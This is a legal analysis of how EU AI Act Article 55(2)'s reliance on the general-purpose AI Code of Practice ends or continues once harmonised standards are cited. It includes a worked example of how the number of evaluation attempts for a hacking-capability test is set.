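Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on the Code until "a harmonised standard" is published, without specifying the standard's subject. Read literally, it ended that reliance on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal cited EN 18286 as a harmonised standard under the Act. Nobody seems to think it did, because EN 18286 deals with quality management for high-risk systems. There must therefore be an unwritten requirement that the standard cover the duty for which a provider relies on the Code. A standard on model evaluation does not cover cybersecurity, so there is little reason why it should end reliance on the Code for cybersecurity.

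The rest of the paragraph fits this reading, because the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". The Commission's practice also fits it. A company that opts out of a chapter of the Code loses the benefits "in that respect", according to the European Commission, and keeps them for the other chapters. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission's adequacy opinion linked the Code's cybersecurity measures specifically to Article 55(1)(d).

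If the first narrow standard ended all reliance on the Code, no signatory could use the Code for incident reporting or security after that, perhaps years before a standard covered either. It is hard to see why anyone would have wanted that. A lawyer could still defend this reading, because the legislators put "to the extent" in the second sentence and left it out of the first, presumably on purpose.

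The same logic should apply when a standard covers only part of a duty. If a standard specified how to record adversarial tests but not who should carry them out, a signatory could still rely on the Code's rules on testers' qualifications.

### What remains of the Code for a duty the standard covers

For a duty that the standard covers, "until" almost certainly means that the right to rely on the Code stops. There are some arguments against this reading. The last sentence of Article 55(2) and Recital 117 both mention codes and standards side by side, with no time limit on either. Article 41 also requires the European Commission to repeal common specifications, which are a temporary instrument, once the Official Journal cites a standard on the same duties. The legislators wrote no such express ending for the Code.

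Standards are also supposed to be voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* points out that providers may ignore them and interpret the law for themselves. If the Code disappeared, a company that disliked the standard would have to do that.

These arguments show only that the Code would still exist, not that providers would keep the right to rely on it. The signatures would remain valid and the Signatory Taskforce could go on meeting, but a court would have to ignore the word "until" to find that nothing had changed.

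The practical difference is small, because the Code never gave a presumption of conformity. A signatory that kept using the Code for evaluation would have to present it as an alternative adequate means, and could cite the Commission's finding that the Code covers Article 55. The signatory would probably lose the Commission's promise to focus on whether it adheres to the Code. The AI Office could also ask why it had not adopted anything from the standard.

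### How the Code can change

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must, "as appropriate", encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, "in particular in light of emerging standards". The word "emerging" lets the Office start before a standard is finished. The public enquiry would be a natural time to start, since the draft is then open to everyone. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation, and the Code's drafters needed just over nine months to write the whole Code, so a revision begun at the enquiry could be ready by the time the standard is cited.

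The paragraph does not let the AI Office rewrite the Code on its own. The Office would have to find drafters and consult the companies. The Commission would then have to assess the new text, taking account of the AI Board's opinion, and signatories would also have to sign it. The Act has no rule for a company that prefers the old version, but the Commission could respond by finding that version no longer adequate.

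The Commission promised regular reviews. The Safety and Security chapter requires companies to keep their own Frameworks up to date, but its chairs left it to the authorities to update the chapter itself. In their statement, included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism with the Code. They wanted reviews about every two years, less thorough than the original drafting, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

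The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, an interval the European Commission adopted, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may propose a streamlined process. According to CADE, technological developments, emerging risks or experience of enforcement could also prompt changes.

Emergency updates would be harder to reconcile with a voluntary code. A company that signed the July 2025 text has not agreed to whatever the AI Office might add at short notice, and it can withdraw if it objects. The Office can achieve some of the same effect by issuing guidance, because the chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in line with that guidance.

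### Four possible outcomes

#### The Code lapses as a means of proof

Article 55(2) lets companies rely on the Code "until" a harmonised standard is published, so that right would end automatically when the Commission cited the standard. The article has no transition period. A company that had spent four months testing a model under the Code could find, a week before release, that it had to defend the same tests as "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission could soften this by treating such companies as acting in good faith for a time, as it did in the first year of the duties.

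The Code would lapse completely only if standards covered all four duties. If the Commission divided Article 55 among several standards, as it did with the high-risk requirements, the Code would lapse in stages.

#### The Code continues for the duties the standard leaves out

This follows from reading Article 55(2) duty by duty, and it also needs no decision. But the Code's commitments depend on each other. If companies evaluated their models under a standard and followed the Code for everything else, the Code's risk tiers and release rules would depend on tests that the Code no longer governed.

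#### The AI Office has the Code revised to point to the standard

Article 56(8) of the AI Act provides the basis for adapting the Code to a new standard. The drafters could replace part of Appendix 3 with a statement that a signatory that follows the standard has carried out the corresponding measures. One of the Code's recitals already says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions.

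The presumption of conformity would still come from the standard alone. The Code could keep requirements that went beyond the standard, but they would have less legal force. A signatory that met the standard and skipped one of the Code's additional tests would break a commitment, but would still be presumed to comply with the legal requirement on evaluation.

#### The Code's text becomes the draft of the standard

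Nothing in the Act prevents the Commission from naming the Code in a standardisation request as the basis for the work, although the Act doesn't mention this possibility. JTC 21 could then start from a complete text. The chairs suggested something similar when they wrote that the chapter "can be a starting point for global standards".

The Code's text would need a lot of work to become a standard. A standard's tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results, and words such as "appropriate" don't meet that requirement. If JTC 21 left them in, following the vague wording would give a company a presumption of conformity. The company that had given its model five attempts and written down its reasons would be harder to challenge than it is today. JTC 21 would also have to remove, or at least justify, the deadlines for reporting to the AI Office, since they concern a company's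 dealings with an authority more than its technical work.

Copying the Code into a standard would not settle the old disputes either. The Code's chairs were able to adopt external evaluation even though companies disliked it, but a standards committee works by consensus, so those companies could try again to remove it.

Most likely, the Code will stay in use for the duties the standard does not cover, and the AI Office will then have it revised. Its continued use requires no action, and Article 56(8) was written to provide for the revision.

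### A signatory with a standard on evaluation only

Suppose the Official Journal cites a standard that covers only the evaluation duty in Article 55(1)(a). The standard requires companies to keep doubling the number of attempts until a doubling raises the success rate by less than five percentage points. A signatory is about to release a model, and its own Framework requires it to add safeguards if the model completes more than 40 percent of 40 hacking tasks.

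The model completes 12 of the 40 tasks (30 percent) with 50 attempts per task, and 13 (32.5 percent) with 100. Because doubling the attempts added only 2.5 percentage points, the company may stop there under the standard, with a result comfortably below its limit.

But the criminals in the company's risk scenario could make 1,600 attempts. If each doubling of the attempts lets the model complete one more task, the four doublings from 100 to 1,600 bring it to 17 tasks, or 42.5 percent. The company would then have to add safeguards before releasing the model.

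| Duty in Article 55(1) | What the signatory can rely on | What that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model | The standard | A presumption that the AI Office has to rebut |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The Code | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption |
| (c) Report serious incidents | The Code, Commitment 9 | The same |
| (d) Protect the model | The Code, Commitment 6 | The same |

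The company could stop at 100 attempts and be presumed to have met the duty in point (a). For point (b) it still relies on the Code, which requires it to match what the people in its misuse scenario could do, and that means 1,600 attempts. If the company released the model after only 100 attempts, the AI Office could accept the evaluation under the standard and still find that the company had failed to assess the risk, so it should run the longer test.

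The signatory also still needs outside evaluators unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. The Commission treats external evaluation as part of the duty to assess and mitigate risks, and this standard does not cover that duty.

Formally, the company can't opt out of the Code's evaluation clauses alone, because opt-outs apply to whole chapters and a single chapter covers everything in Article 55. The company would stay a signatory, rely on the standard for its presumption of conformity, and record in its Model Report which clauses of each document it had followed.

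If a court later decided that any relevant standard ends reliance on the Code for all four duties, the company could still submit its existing records on incidents and security as alternative adequate means of compliance. The gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code would be short, because those measures already follow the Code.

### If the standard is weaker than the Code

JTC 21 could well produce a standard that requires less than the Code, especially if the Commission reused the less demanding definition of the state of the art from its request for high-risk AI standards. The example's doubling clause is weaker in another way, because it lets a company stop while a patient attacker would still be making progress.

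The Commission can refuse to cite such a standard. Member states and the European Parliament can also object, before or after citation, under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's regulation on standardisation. They must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults experts or the relevant committee and then decides. Before citation, it can cite the standard, cite it with a restriction, or refuse. After citation, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, but only after member-state representatives have voted on the decision. It can also ask CEN and CENELEC to revise the standard.

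A restriction would often be more useful than a withdrawal. In the example, the Commission could cite the whole standard except the clause on when to stop. Companies would keep the presumption for planning and recording their tests, but would go back to the Code for the number of attempts.

Companies, evaluators and campaign groups have no right to object formally, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. These rules may change before any standard on general-purpose models exists, because the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation.

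An objector would have to show that the standard falls short of Article 55, not just that the Code requires more. In its Q&A, the European Commission describes the Code as "a way" to demonstrate compliance, which implies that there are others. But the Commission also says there that the Code does not extend the Act's obligations. If the Code requires only what the Act already requires, a standard that requires much less is probably inadequate. The objection would be strongest on outdated tests, because the Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, and weakest on external evaluators, whom Article 55 does not mention.

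Withdrawing the standard's citation would end the presumption, and it would be unclear whether providers could rely on the Code again. On a strict reading they could not, because "until" refers to an event that has already happened. That reading would defeat the purpose of the phrase, which is to give providers something to rely on while there is no standard. A court would probably let them return to the Code, especially if it had accepted that only a cited standard counts. The Commission could help by confirming this in the decision that withdraws the citation. A provider that had dismantled its procedures under the Code would still have to rebuild them.

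### Common rules under Article 56(9)

A new standard could also show that the Code was out of date. The Commission could then reassess the Code, find it inadequate and set common rules for Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act, after a vote by member-state representatives. Unlike common specifications, these rules do not require a standardisation request to have failed first.

A provider might object that this power has expired. Article 56(9) allows common rules if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deems it inadequate. Inadequacy has its own "if", so the date appears to apply only to a code that was never finished. Recital 117, however, applies a single time limit ("by the time this Regulation becomes applicable") to both cases. On that reading, a code that was adequate in August 2025 could never lead to common rules, even if it later became inadequate.

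The article should prevail over the recital, particularly because Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. This continuing duty is consistent with a power that the Commission can use later.

Common rules could not quickly fix a weak standard, because an implementing act ranks below the AI Act and so could not remove the presumption that Article 40(1) gives to companies that follow a cited standard. If the common rules required 1,600 attempts and the standard allowed 100, a company could stop at 100 and still claim the presumption on evaluation. To prevent that, the Commission would first have to restrict or withdraw the citation. Common rules would be more useful for duties that the standard left out, if the Code no longer covered them adequately.

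### Leaving the Code through a weaker standard

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but at present it would then have to prove that its own methods were adequate. If a weak standard on evaluation were published, a signatory could leave the Code and switch to it, do less testing, and be in a stronger legal position on evaluation than it was under the Code. Meta, which never signed the Code, could get the same benefit.

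On the other duties, however, the company would have to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for everything the standard did not cover. For a company that wants to leave the Code, a narrow standard is therefore a poor option, while a lenient standard that covered all four duties would be a very good one. The large developers in JTC 21 would have a reason to argue for breadth as well as leniency.

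The AI Office could still run its own tests on the model, rebut the presumption and, if the risk was serious enough, make the provider reduce it. But the Office would have to use these powers one model at a time, and each case would need staff that it does not have.

The Commission would do better to set the Code's evaluation clauses as the minimum in the standardisation request. It could then reject a weaker standard for not matching the request, without having to argue about what Article 55 requires. Such a mismatch is also one of the conditions for the Commission to adopt common specifications, so companies that pushed for a lenient standard would risk having the Commission write the rules instead.
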